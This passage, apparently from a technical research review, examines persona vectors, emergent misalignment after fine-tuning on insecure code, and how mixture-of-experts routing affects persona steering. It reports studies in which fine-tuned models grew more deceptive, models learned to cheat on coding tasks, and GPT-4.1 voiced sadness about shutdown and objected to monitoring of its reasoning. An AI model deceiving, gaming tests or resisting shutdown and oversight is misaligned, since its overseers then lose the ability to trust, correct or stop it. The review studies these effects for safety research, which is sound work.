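The ratio changed only slightly in most layers. Averaged over all 94 layers, the change from the original model was 0.52 percentage points lower for the insecure version than for the secure one. The difference was clearest in the final layers. At the last layer, the insecure version's ratio was 10.5% below the original's, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the one secure code caused. A drop of 10.5% would take the ratio in the first toy example from 2.9 to 2.6, still well above the 1.5 in the second, so "collapse" is a strong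 word for this change.

### Other explanations for the drop

Costa and Vicente fine-tuned Qwen3-235B once on each dataset. They recalculated the ratio on 60 random samples of 80% of the characters, which shows how much it depends on the choice of characters but not how much it would vary between training runs. Training runs can differ considerably. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, three open models became significantly more misaligned on insecure code with one random seed but not with another. A gap of 7 points between two single runs could therefore be partly chance.

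The effect's location in the last layer is also a problem, because the model uses that layer's output to choose its next token. If the insecure version tends to begin its replies in the same few ways whatever the character, its final activations would look more alike even if its knowledge of the characters were intact. Both fine-tunes of Qwen3-235B had lost about half their coherence, so a change in how replies begin is quite possible. Researchers could check this by averaging activations over whole responses, as Lu and colleagues did, or by testing whether a simple classifier can still tell the characters apart in the middle layers.

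A darker Assistant might also distort the characters even if nothing else were damaged. *Many Are My Names* found that Llama 3.1 8B keeps many of the Assistant's features when it role-plays. If Qwen3-235B does the same, a change in its Assistant could affect some characters more than others, which would alter the participation ratio. Costa and Vicente acknowledge that reweighting can be more complex than shifting every character equally.

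They also tried to rule out a dark persona by asking the original GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B to play eight toxic characters, including a vindictive gossip columnist and a cult lieutenant. These characters gave low ratings to care and fairness, whereas the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly. This is good evidence that those models had not adopted an openly cruel persona like these eight, but weaker evidence against a deceptive one, which might well claim to value care and fairness. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, deception was the behaviour that increased most.

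Costa and Vicente didn't record which experts Qwen3-235B used, so the change might lie partly in the routing. This is plausible because *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that restoring the original routing caused safety gains from fine-tuning to collapse. Qwen3.5-397B ran with its thinking mode off, and no one outside OpenAI can inspect the internals of the GPT models. The agreement between open and closed models therefore covers only behaviour without reasoning traces, and the activation result comes from one open model.

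There is also no causal test. Costa and Vicente suggest training a model on harmful data while penalising changes to its role-play answers. If the Assistant still became misaligned, its misalignment would be separable from the changes in role-play. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports related interventions, but on Qwen2.5, an older family of smaller models.

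### Fine-tuning at this size with Tinker

Reading activations from a 235-billion-parameter model takes one or two servers, but training the model normally takes far more. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Qwen3-235B take up 470 GB. Full fine-tuning also stores a gradient (the direction in which to change the weight) and usually two running averages for every parameter. At four bytes per value, these add about 2.8 TB.

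Costa and Vicente avoided this cost by using Tinker, a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines Lab. Thinking Machines runs the training on its own clusters and handles scheduling and hardware failures, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*. Qwen3-235B was available from the launch. The company later dropped its waiting list and added Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*.

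Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, the adapter. For a weight matrix W, the new matrix is

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a constant, and B and A are two thin matrices. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, the setting Costa and Vicente used, B has 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many as W. Only these need gradients and running averages, so training takes little more hardware than running the model. Several users can also share one copy of the original weights, each with their own adapter.

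Small adapters could learn a persona differently from full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that the two perform equally well on small and medium-sized datasets, provided the adapter covers the expert layers as well as attention. In its mixture-of-experts test, on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, the company gave every expert its own adapter. But these experiments measured prediction error and success at mathematics, so they don't show whether the two methods have the same side effects on a model's character. Because the GPT models here had full fine-tuning and the Qwen models had adapters, the direction of the changes can be compared across the two groups more safely than the size of the changes.

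An adapter is also easy to move between machines, so a researcher can add it to her own copy of an open model and read the activations, which is impossible with a fine-tuned GPT-4o.

Repeating the study several times would be cheap. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists training on Qwen3.5-397B at $6.60 per million tokens. If the 6,000 code examples averaged 500 tokens, one run would cost about $20:

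6,000 × 500 = 3 million tokens
3 × $6.60 ≈ $20

Ten runs on each dataset would cost around $400 and show whether the drop in the participation ratio is larger than the usual variation between runs. But researchers can no longer do this for Qwen3-235B on Tinker, because the service retired the instruction-tuned version in June 2026. They would have to train it on their own hardware or move to Qwen3.5-397B. Tinker also offers the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that model always reasons before answering, and training it on short answers could disrupt its reasoning.

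### Other characters trained into large open models

In the broadest test of emergent misalignment on open models, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. On a scale from 0 to 10, insecure code lowered DeepSeek's alignment by 3.1 and 4.4 points more than secure code did, and Qwen3-235B's by 1.0 and 1.2. GPT-4o fell between the two, at 2.4.

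Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, the effect correlated with total parameters at 0.67. The paper suggests a threshold at about 200 billion parameters. If that is right, studies of small models could miss the effect, which would be a strong reason to study large ones. But the effect doesn't consistently rise with the number of parameters used per token. Llama 3.1 70B uses more per token than DeepSeek-V3.1 or Qwen3-235B, yet it showed a significant effect with only one seed. Size also can't be the whole explanation, because the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 showed about half the effect of the chat version, which has the same number of parameters. And all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, including the small ones.

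The timing of the misalignment may explain why Costa and Vicente's DeepSeek run failed. Schreiber and Goldstein used batches of 128 examples and about 43 training steps. By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding task and was not yet significantly misaligned. Costa and Vicente used batches of four, so a single pass through 6,000 examples would take 1,500 steps. The two studies differ in other settings too, but gentler training might have kept DeepSeek usable and given Qwen3-235B a healthier control. Recording the participation ratio at several points during training would show whether it falls when the misalignment appears or only later, as coherence breaks down.

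Fine-tuning can also change an Assistant without harmful code. *Consciousness Cluster* (2026) trained GPT-4.1, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 600 short examples in which an AI says that it is conscious and has feelings, then tested 20 preferences that the training data never mentioned. After training, GPT-4.1 sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down and objected to people monitoring its reasoning. The two open models shifted in the same directions, but less. The direction of change also carried over from a closed model to open ones with insecure code. Because the open models shifted less here, an experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1 could underestimate how much the same training would change GPT-4.1.

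*When AI Says It Feels* (2026) trained models on text about autonomy and inner perception, then measured several parts of cooperation separately, such as accuracy when the user holds a wrong opinion and willingness to change an answer under pressure. These parts did not change together across models, which is another reason to be careful with the word "cooperative" that *Consciousness Cluster* uses for its retrained models. A single score for how much the Assistant has changed could hide such differences.

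Bad behaviour learned by reinforcement may spread less. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Both learned to cheat, including in new kinds of tasks, but neither became egregiously misaligned. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, so size alone doesn't cause narrow bad behaviour to become broad misalignment.

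A general rule for how far a trained persona spreads would make these results easier to compare. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, propose one. They fine-tuned models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic and measured how often the same behaviour appeared on others. The two rates, p_in on the trained topic and p_out on another, roughly follow a straight line after a standard transformation:

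Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With made-up values of a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would have a position of 0.1 on the other topic, which is a rate of about 54%. A model at 50% on medical questions would have a position of −0.5, or a rate of about 31%.

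For a given pair of topics, models from different families mostly fell near the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved a model along the line, while changing which layers the researchers trained altered the slope. The slope from medical questions to do-it-yourself questions was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three, so unsafe behaviour learned in the last layers spread less. This is another reason for caution about Qwen3-235B, where the clearest change was in the final layers, although the layers where training happens may not be the layers where its effects show up.

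All five models in that study have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and none is a mixture-of-experts model. One of them, Falcon Mamba, isn't a transformer and still fell near the shared lines, so the rule may hold across architectures. But the predictions were less reliable for models left out of the fit, especially for unsafe answers, where the line explained a median of 67% of the variation, compared with 94% for sycophancy. Testing the rule on Qwen3.5-397B would take perhaps 20 to 30 fine-tunes, which would cost a few hundred dollars at Tinker's prices, plus the cost of generating and judging the answers.

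## Whether a persona shows in the choice of experts

Costa and Vicente did not record which experts Qwen3-235B used, so it is unclear whether its characters differ in routing as well as in activations. In any mixture-of-experts model, if two characters such as a pirate and a lawyer use partly different experts, a persona vector mixes changes in routing with changes in activations, and adding it back to the residual stream may not reproduce both.

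### From a persona prompt to a change of experts

For a token with vector h, the expert block computes the following:

r_i = w_i · h

T = the k experts with the highest scores r_i

g_i = exp(r_i) / Σ exp(r_j), where the sum runs over the experts j in T

output = S(h) + Σ g_i E_i(h), where the sum runs over the experts i in T

Here w_i is the router's learned vector for expert i, and g_i is the weight of that expert's output. S is the shared expert, which some models, including Qwen3, do not have. Designs also differ in how they calculate the weights.

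Suppose the system prompt tells the model to answer as a pirate. Attention carries information from the prompt to every token of the response, so h differs from what it would be without the prompt. The scores depend on h, so they change too, and if they change enough, other experts enter T. Their outputs go into the residual stream, which feeds the next layer's router, so the selection there may change as well.

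Steering can have the same effect. Adding αv to h changes the score of expert i by α(w_i · v). Suppose four experts score 2.0, 1.1, 1.0 and −0.5, and the model uses the top two, with weights of 0.71 and 0.29. If a steering vector raises only the third score, by 0.05, the selection and the weights stay the same. If it raises that score by 0.2, expert 3 replaces expert 2, and the weights become 0.69 for expert 1 and 0.31 for expert 3.

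The effect on the persona depends on the experts' outputs. Suppose the outputs of experts 1, 2 and 3 have projections of 1, 2 and −2 on the persona vector. The block's contribution to the projection then falls from 1.29 to 0.07, even though the researcher was steering towards the persona. With other experts, it could just as easily have jumped upwards. The effect of steering could therefore be uneven, because the choice of experts may stay the same over a range of steering strengths and then change suddenly.

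Averaging over tokens may hide these jumps. The gap between the last expert selected and the first one left out varies from token to token, so a given push swaps experts for some tokens and not for others. If it swaps them for 30 tokens in 100, the average contribution in the example is about 0.92. As the push grows, more tokens switch and the average falls smoothly, even though the contribution at each of those tokens jumps. A smooth curve of trait score against steering strength therefore doesn't prove that the routing stayed the same. The jumps matter most when much depends on a single token, such as the first word of a response.

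The example exaggerates the size of one swap. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) reports that the top expert in Qwen3-30B normally has a weight of about 0.42. The model uses eight experts per token, so the other seven share 0.58. The lowest-ranked expert is the easiest to displace, and its weight is typically 0.08 or less. But swaps can add up across the model's 48 layers.

Researchers can separate the two parts of a persona's effect by running the same text under a persona prompt (+) and a neutral one (−). If y(h, T) is the block's output with vector h and experts T, then

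y(h₊, T₊) − y(h₋, T₋) = [y(h₊, T₋) − y(h₋, T₋)] + [y(h₊, T₊) − y(h₊, T₋)]

The first bracket is the shift within the same experts, and the second is the effect of changing experts. An ordinary persona vector gives only their sum.

### Topic moves the router more than manner does

Logs of expert use under different personas seem to be rare. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) reports something close, using a model that simulates people seeking emotional support. A small router (15,881 parameters) divides the simulated people among several experts. A plot of the routing weights shows clear clusters, each dominated by one expert, but some separation was inevitable because the plot colours each dialogue by its largest weight. The router was also built specifically for these characters, whereas a general model's router is trained with the rest of the model to predict text.

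*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about general models. It compared the routing of coding and translation requests with and without a fixed prefix that leads the model to decline. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same, was only 0.035 for coding and 0.010 for translation, far less than the divergence between the two tasks. In another comparison, requests that shared a topic but differed in intent had a divergence of 0.10, against about 0.23 for random pairs.

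If personas behave like this, a change of character would leave most of the routing unchanged, and persona vectors would mainly describe shifts within the same experts. But declining a request is a much simpler change than speaking as a pirate, which also changes the vocabulary, and routing is sensitive to words and their context. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) found that, in a model with only about 80 million parameters, 86% of the experts used for the word "bank" were different after "muddy river" than after "the central".

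Comparing counts of the experts used by a pirate persona and a lawyer persona would therefore pick up many differences in vocabulary. Running the same response through the model under each persona's system prompt would remove that problem.

### Steering by choosing the experts

Several groups have changed a model's behaviour by changing its routing and leaving the residual stream alone. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, introduced a method called SteerMoE and tested it on six models, the largest of them gpt-oss-120b. They run pairs of contrasting prompts and compare how often each expert is active:

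Δ_i = (share of tokens using expert i in the first set) − (share in the second set)

An expert that processes 12% of the tokens in one set and 4% in the other has a difference of 0.08. During generation, SteerMoE raises the scores of the experts with the largest positive differences to just above the highest score in the layer, and lowers the scores of those with the most negative differences to just below the lowest. The router then chooses the remaining experts as usual.

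In one experiment, Fayyaz and colleagues tried to make models rely on a supplied document instead of their own knowledge. They paired each question with the passage that contained the answer and the same question without it, and counted experts only on the question's tokens, so the words compared were identical. The table gives accuracy before and after steering, in percent.

| Test | OLMoE (7B) | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-120b |
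|---|---|---|---|
| Documents contradict each other | 40 → 45 | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 |
| Document lacks the answer | 26 → 38 | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 |
| Document has altered facts | 68 → 70 | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 |
| Trivia with altered facts | 82 → 82 | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 |
| One altered sentence | 97 → 94 | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 |
| Ordinary reading test (control) | 84 → 83 | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 |

The gains were fairly consistent in the two larger models, and the control hardly changed. The experts most closely linked to the behaviour were in the middle layers. Fayyaz and colleagues cite earlier findings that early and late layers specialise mainly in vocabulary. In Qwen3-235B, the clearest change after harmful training was in the last layers, so it may reflect wording more than character.

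The same count would work with two system prompts, which would test a persona rather than trust in a document. Qwen3-30B has 48 × 128 = 6,144 experts, and some will differ between any two sets of text. To guard against such chance findings, researchers could pick the experts on one half of the responses and check them on the other. They can also force only a limited number of experts. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), which steered four models of 26 to 120 billion parameters, activated no more experts per layer than the model normally uses. In gpt-oss-120b that is four out of 128.

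te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MASCing*, came closer to a trait of the Assistant. They wanted models to stop giving personal opinions on political questions. Instead of counting experts, they trained a small recurrent network to predict from the router scores whether the model would take a position. They then searched for a sparse set of changes to the scores, a mask, that altered this prediction, and added the mask to the real model's router:

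r′ = r + α × σ × mask

where σ is the usual spread of the scores in that layer. On average across four models, the share of political questions on which the model took no position rose from 31.8% to 75.4%. The steered models usually said that they had no personal opinion and went on to give neutral information. The share of other questions they declined rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The effect varied widely, from 17 points in Mixtral 8x7B to 64 in Qwen3-30B, and none of the four has more than 47 billion parameters.

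In a different test, te Lintelo and colleagues used masks to raise the share of multi-turn jailbreak conversations that seven models withstood from 52.5% to 83.9%. They applied the masks only to the prompt's tokens and let the router work normally during the response. Changing how the model processed its instructions was enough to change what it wrote afterwards. A persona prompt also has to affect the response in this way.

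### Changing the experts without changing the character

These results show that experts can affect behaviour, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour by switching experts. Athmaram and colleagues tested the effect of expert choice alone. They identified the experts to which Qwen3-30B most often routed a group of related tokens, then added a constant to those experts' scores in the middle layers. This steering did not change the vector that each expert received, so any initial effect came from which experts were chosen and how much weight their outputs were given.

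The effect of forcing the model to use particular experts depended on the target. When the researchers forced the colon in a line of computer code onto the experts normally used for the colon in clock times, the model wrote digits in place of code. Digits rose from 9% of the output to 79%, compared with 2% for randomly chosen experts. Forcing the experts used for religious words made such words about seven times as likely as forcing random experts did, even though the researchers had identified those experts from Chinese text and measured English words. The probability was still under 1%. Money was the other topic that responded strongly, but the generated text contained no more money words than it did with random experts.

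Athmaram and colleagues think formats persist because they reinforce themselves. Once the model has written a digit, another digit becomes more likely. Steering only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60%. A persona might persist in the same way, since a model that has written one sentence as a pirate will probably write the next one as a pirate too. If so, briefly changing the experts at the start of a response could have a lasting effect, though no one appears to have tested this.

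One concern is that the intervention raised the target expert's weight from the usual 0.42 to about 0.96. The religious experts still had an effect at a weight of 0.42, but not at 0.125, an equal share among eight experts. Removing one naturally selected expert also had no reliable effect, perhaps because the others compensated.

The method worked less well in other models. For religion, the effect was 3.2 times that of random experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.3 times in OLMoE and 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Athmaram and colleagues suspect that no single expert handles a topic in DeepSeek because it has always-active shared experts and many small routed ones. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 also have shared experts, so expert steering might be weaker in them. However, MASCing's jailbreak defence worked about as well in an older 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with shared experts as in the others.

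Combining traits could be harder still. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's tiny model, steering towards an expert for time words raised the probability of those words by 567%. When the researchers also steered towards an expert for place names in the same layer, the increase fell to 41%. When they instead paired the time expert with a number expert in another layer, the increase was 513%. A persona with several traits might therefore need experts in several layers.

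### Steering the stream and ignoring the router

Goodfire found that residual-stream directions work in Kimi K2 Thinking, and Lederman and Mahowald found the same in Qwen3-235B. Both are much larger mixture-of-experts models, and neither group gave the router any special treatment, so rerouting evidently doesn't make steering impossible. But neither group compared free routing with fixed routing, so their results can't show how much rerouting strengthens or weakens the effect.

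Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary steering was weak in six smaller models. On average, it raised the share of questions on which a model preferred the true answer from 41.0% to 42.2%. It also raised the success rate for replacing one fact with another from 16.8% to 28.8%.

Their alternative removes the part of the steering vector that affects the router's scores. If w_i · u = 0 for every expert, adding u leaves all the scores in that layer unchanged. They also correct the scores in selected later layers, because the altered stream would otherwise change the routing there. This version reached 46.5% on true answers and 80.4% on replacing facts with the plain difference of means, the calculation behind persona vectors. Their best variant reached 58.6% and 96.3%.

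These gains came with more errors on related facts. The models originally got a related fact right 85.0% of the time. This fell to 68.8% with ordinary steering and to 13.8% when the new method used the difference of means. Some of the improvement may therefore come from stronger steering. The ordinary baseline also built its vectors differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the routing.

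In a large model, removing the router's directions from a persona vector should change the vector little. Kimi K2 has 384 experts per layer and a residual-stream width of 7,168, so the router's choice depends on at most 384 directions, and removing them from a random vector would take away about 5% of its squared length. A persona vector isn't random and could lose more. Measuring the loss would require only the vector and the router's weights, and a large loss would be an early warning that steering will change which experts are chosen.

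### Experts that change between runs

Even without steering, a model can send the same text to different experts on different runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the result. That order depends on the GPU program, which can vary with the number of requests a server batches together. The difference usually stays small in a dense model, but in a mixture-of-experts model it can change which expert is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software, gives the example of a token that is sent to experts 2 and 7 in one program and 2 and 8 in another.

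Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often the same text is routed to different experts when the software changes. They had Qwen3-30B answer 2,048 mathematics problems on SGLang, then ran the same text through Megatron, a training program. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer. If the differences were independent across the model's 48 layers, more than 99% of tokens would be affected, so the differences seem to cluster on certain tokens.

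Most of these changes had little effect on the output. The average divergence between the two programs' token probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a dense 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. When Ma and colleagues made Megatron use the experts recorded in SGLang, the divergence fell to 0.00075, so routing accounted for most of the gap between the mixture-of-experts model and the dense one. Large disagreements about single tokens also became about ten times rarer.

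Routing probably differs more between two different programs than between two runs on one server, so the 10% is likely a high estimate for batching alone. Persona researchers still have reason to run the same prompt under the same persona twice. If 4% of routing decisions change between identical runs and 5% change between a pirate and the Assistant, the persona explains very little of that 5%.

A persona vector averaged over thousands of tokens should be fairly safe from this noise, as long as the swaps don't favour one direction. Single-token measurements, including the 1,000 last-token vectors from Qwen3-235B, are more exposed. Replaying finished text, as Goodfire did, could also select some experts that the model did not use when writing it.

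### Holding the routing fixed

Recording which experts are selected takes little storage. According to *Miles v0.1*, SGLang can return them along with the generated tokens, as one 32-bit number per selected expert. For Kimi K2, with about 60 expert layers and eight routed experts per token, this is about 2 KB per token. The 330,000 responses of the Assistant Axis design would need about 190 GB at 300 tokens each.

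With those records, researchers could measure how much of a persona's effect passes through the choice of experts:

1. Run the model without steering and record the experts for every token.
2. Add the persona vector and let the router choose freely.
3. Add the same vector but force the model to use the recorded experts.
4. Leave the vector out and force the experts from the freely steered run.

If steps 2 and 3 have the same effect, the persona direction works within the original experts. A weaker effect in step 3 would mean that rerouting helps produce the persona, and a stronger effect would mean that rerouting weakens it. Step 4 shows the effect of changing experts without the vector. Repeating the steps with a random vector of the same length would show whether any of these effects are specific to personas.

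The procedure is harder to apply to generated text, because once steering changes a word, the recorded experts belong to a different sentence. The simplest solution is to use a fixed text and measure the projections and next-token probabilities. Training software can already replay recorded experts this way. To study the model's own steered writing, researchers would need to run an unsteered copy in parallel, feed each new word to the copy and use the copy's routing in the steered model. This roughly doubles the computation. They would also have to decide whether to fix the weight given to each expert as well as the selection, since steering can change the weights without swapping any experts.

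Zhang and colleagues made their main comparison on Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters. Across four steering methods, the average success rate was 9.5% when the routing could change and 51.8% when they kept the original routing. This is the strongest evidence that rerouting can spoil steering, but it does not concern personas. Mixtral also uses only two of eight experts per token, so each swap replaces a large part of the block's output. Kimi K2 uses eight of 384 plus a shared expert, so a swap there should matter less.

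No one appears to have run the comparison on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, or with a persona vector on a mixture-of-experts model of any size. By the earlier estimates for Kimi K2 Thinking, generating 1,500 short responses costs about $5, so steps 1 to 3 would cost around $20 for one steering setting, including the unsteered copy. The main obstacle is probably software, because the inference server would have to accept a list of experts as well as return one.

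## gpt-oss-20b and the DeepSeek-R1 distillates: personas and long reasoning traces

*Steering at the Source* (2026) summarizes the persona-vector method as averaging activations over all the tokens of a response. In a reasoning model, most of those tokens can belong to the reasoning trace.

Suppose a model writes a 4,000-token trace with an average projection of 0.2, then a 300-token answer with an average projection of 2.0. The average over the whole response is

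(4,000 × 0.2 + 300 × 2.0) / 4,300 ≈ 0.33

The answer shows the persona ten times as strongly as the trace but makes up only 7% of the tokens. A researcher who saw only the 0.33 would conclude that the model had barely taken on the persona, even though a user reading the answer would see it in full.

### Which tokens to average

Pooling the tokens can also distort the persona vector itself. Let w be the trace's share of the tokens, t the mean activation in the trace and a the mean activation in the answer. The pooled mean is

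m = wt + (1 − w)a

Now suppose a system prompt makes the model think for longer but changes nothing else, so that t and a stay the same. The persona vector should be zero, but pooling gives

m₊ − m₋ = (w₊ − w₋)(t − a)

When answers are 300 tokens long, reasoning traces of 4,000 and 1,000 tokens make up 93% and 77% of their responses. About 16% of the difference between trace and answer therefore ends up in the "persona" vector, even though the character is the same. Averaging the trace and the answer separately removes this error.

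The error matters only if traces and answers differ inside the model, and they seem to. Goodfire found that the active autoencoder features in the full DeepSeek-R1 shift strongly between the prompt, the trace and the answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning models give their answer tokens log-probabilities 3% to 20% higher than their trace tokens. Training may explain part of the difference. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that developers train the answer to be readable as a solution, but many training methods don't constrain the trace as long as it leads to a good answer.

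Even ordinary kinds of text can yield different vectors for the same persona. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from descriptions, dialogue and narration in Apertus-8B, and vectors for the same persona had cosine similarities below 0.5 across these kinds of text. Vectors from dialogue had an average steering effect of 18.6 on dialogue but only 5.3 on narration, though the results varied a lot between prompts. A vector extracted from answers may also have less effect on a reasoning trace.

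Researchers have five main options:

| Tokens averaged | What the projection measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer together | Mostly the trace | Changes with the length of the trace |
| Trace only | The character in which the model deliberates | Users may never meet this character |
| Answer only | The character that users meet | Misses anything that happens before the answer |
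| Each separately | Both characters and the gap between them | Needs two vectors, each with its own checks |
| Successive stretches of the response | Shifts of character within one response | Noisy, and the direction may change meaning along the way |

Averaging over the answer alone comes closest to the measurement in the Assistant Axis study, which used responses without traces. The two still differ slightly because every answer token can attend to the trace.

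The user's tokens should stay out of the average in any case. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a model's activations were capped only while it wrote its own turns. The cap changed which persona answered but barely moved the user's tokens on the Assistant Axis. The paper suggests that the model uses the axis to represent the user during the user's turn. Reasoning traces often begin by restating what the user wants, so some of their tokens may also describe the user. Leaving out the first paragraph of each trace would be an easy way to check this guess.

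### Fifty-three traits in gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B

Zeng and colleagues ran the recipe on gpt-oss-20b, a small mixture-of-experts model that reasons before it answers, and on the dense Qwen3-8B. They averaged over "the response tokens" but don't specify whether these include the reasoning trace, or whether they turned off Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, which is on by default. They capped each response at 1,000 tokens, and a long trace could use up most of them. Their results may therefore reflect traces, answers or a mixture of the two.

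They labelled each trait by its score without steering and its gain, which is the rise in score at the highest steering strength, averaged over the layers they tried. There are three labels:

- Natural: the model already scores at least 70, and steering adds no more than 10 points.
- Steerable: the model scores below 70, and steering adds at least 10 points.
- Intractable: the model scores below 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points, or the recipe produces no usable examples.

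A trait that rises from 20 to 45 is labelled steerable, one that rises from 20 to 25 intractable, and one that rises from 85 to 88 natural. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but the labels are fairly robust to changes in them. Moving the 70-point cut-off by five points either way changed no labels, and moving the 10-point cut-off by five changed at most ten labels per model.

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean gain |
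|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| General character | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agentic tasks | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

The general character row for gpt-oss-20b covers only 18 traits, because the model would not write the examples needed for "evil".

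The same six of 17 clinician traits, including empathy and epistemic humility, are natural in both models. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the 17 as desirable, including all six. Post-training seems to have given both Assistants much the same professional manner, even though different companies trained them.

Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b differ much more in general character, where Qwen3-8B has 16 steerable traits and gpt-oss-20b has seven. The remaining traits are either already present or hard to produce. The comparison can't show that reasoning explains the difference, because the models come from different developers and also differ in size, post-training and whether they use a mixture of experts. gpt-oss-20b also judged all the responses, including its own. The researchers compared its scores with another judge's on three traits and found similar patterns, but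 the responses came from a third model, so this check doesn't rule out a bias towards its own writing.

Steering gpt-oss-20b towards humour unexpectedly lowered its humour score by 27 points on average. The steering vector may have been drawn mostly from reasoning traces, in which case it would represent how the model plans a joke more than how it tells one. Steering might also have made the responses less coherent, which would spoil most jokes.

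Steering usually worked best at layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 of 24 in gpt-oss-20b, which are similar relative depths (56% and 63%). The researchers mostly tried every fifth layer, so the true peaks could be a few layers away.

### Sweeps and a cheaper screen

A full sweep for one trait, with five layers and six strengths, took 9.6 hours for Qwen3-8B on one H100 and 12.6 hours for gpt-oss-20b on one H200. A sweep of gpt-oss-20b on an H100 took 3.0 hours, but the researchers had to shorten the responses to fit the GPU's memory. Shortening responses is risky with a reasoning model because it can cut off the answer and leave only the trace. Without shortened responses, sweeping all 53 traits would take about 510 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 670 for gpt-oss-20b, and a trillion-parameter model with long traces would need far more.

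Zeng and colleagues therefore tested whether they could predict the label from the score without steering, using 20 to 40 prompts per trait. The prediction matched the full sweep for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. If they had swept only the traits predicted to be steerable, they would have missed only one steerable trait, optimism in gpt-oss-20b, which was a borderline case.

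The shortcut needs only text, so researchers could also apply it to closed models. They could see which traits a closed Assistant already has and compare that list with a large open model's before assuming that the two respond alike to steering. A low score would be harder to interpret, because it usually meant that a trait was steerable in these two small models, but no one has checked this on a large model.

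### Refusals inside the trace

When Zeng and colleagues steered gpt-oss-20b towards harmful behaviour, the model sometimes began to reason towards harmful content, then returned to its safety policies within the reasoning trace and refused. The researchers connect this to OpenAI's training, which teaches the model to consult such policies while it reasons.

A single mean over the trace would describe these responses badly because it would combine the part before the turn with the part after it, and the answer alone would look as though steering had done nothing. A series of projections along the trace could show where the turn happened and whether the persona direction weakened first. If the projection stayed high while the model declined, the vector would be measuring something other than willingness to do harm.

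### Eight reasoning personas, token by token

In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann and colleagues measured projections this way at every token of a response. They used eight personas based on a theory of how people solve problems: interpreter, analyst, planner, solver, explorer, verifier, monitor and arbiter. For instance, the interpreter restates the problem, the monitor watches for confusion, and the arbiter commits to an answer. These personas are closer to ways of working than to characters such as a pirate or a therapist.

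For models that write reasoning traces, they built the vectors only from tokens after the trace, then projected the whole response, including the trace, onto those vectors. This assumes that "verifier" has the same direction during the trace and after it, which the Apertus-8B results give some reason to doubt.

Three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B) and one ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, in at most 3,072 tokens. On average, the interpreter direction was strongest at the start and the arbiter direction at the end, and the explorer and solver directions were active in between.

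To see whether the projections matched the text, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B label every paragraph with one of the eight personas. They also ranked the personas by their projections in each paragraph. A paragraph scores 1 if the labelled persona ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Random rankings would score 0.34 on average. The table compares the projections with a baseline that uses the same ranking for every paragraph, ordered from the most common label to the least.

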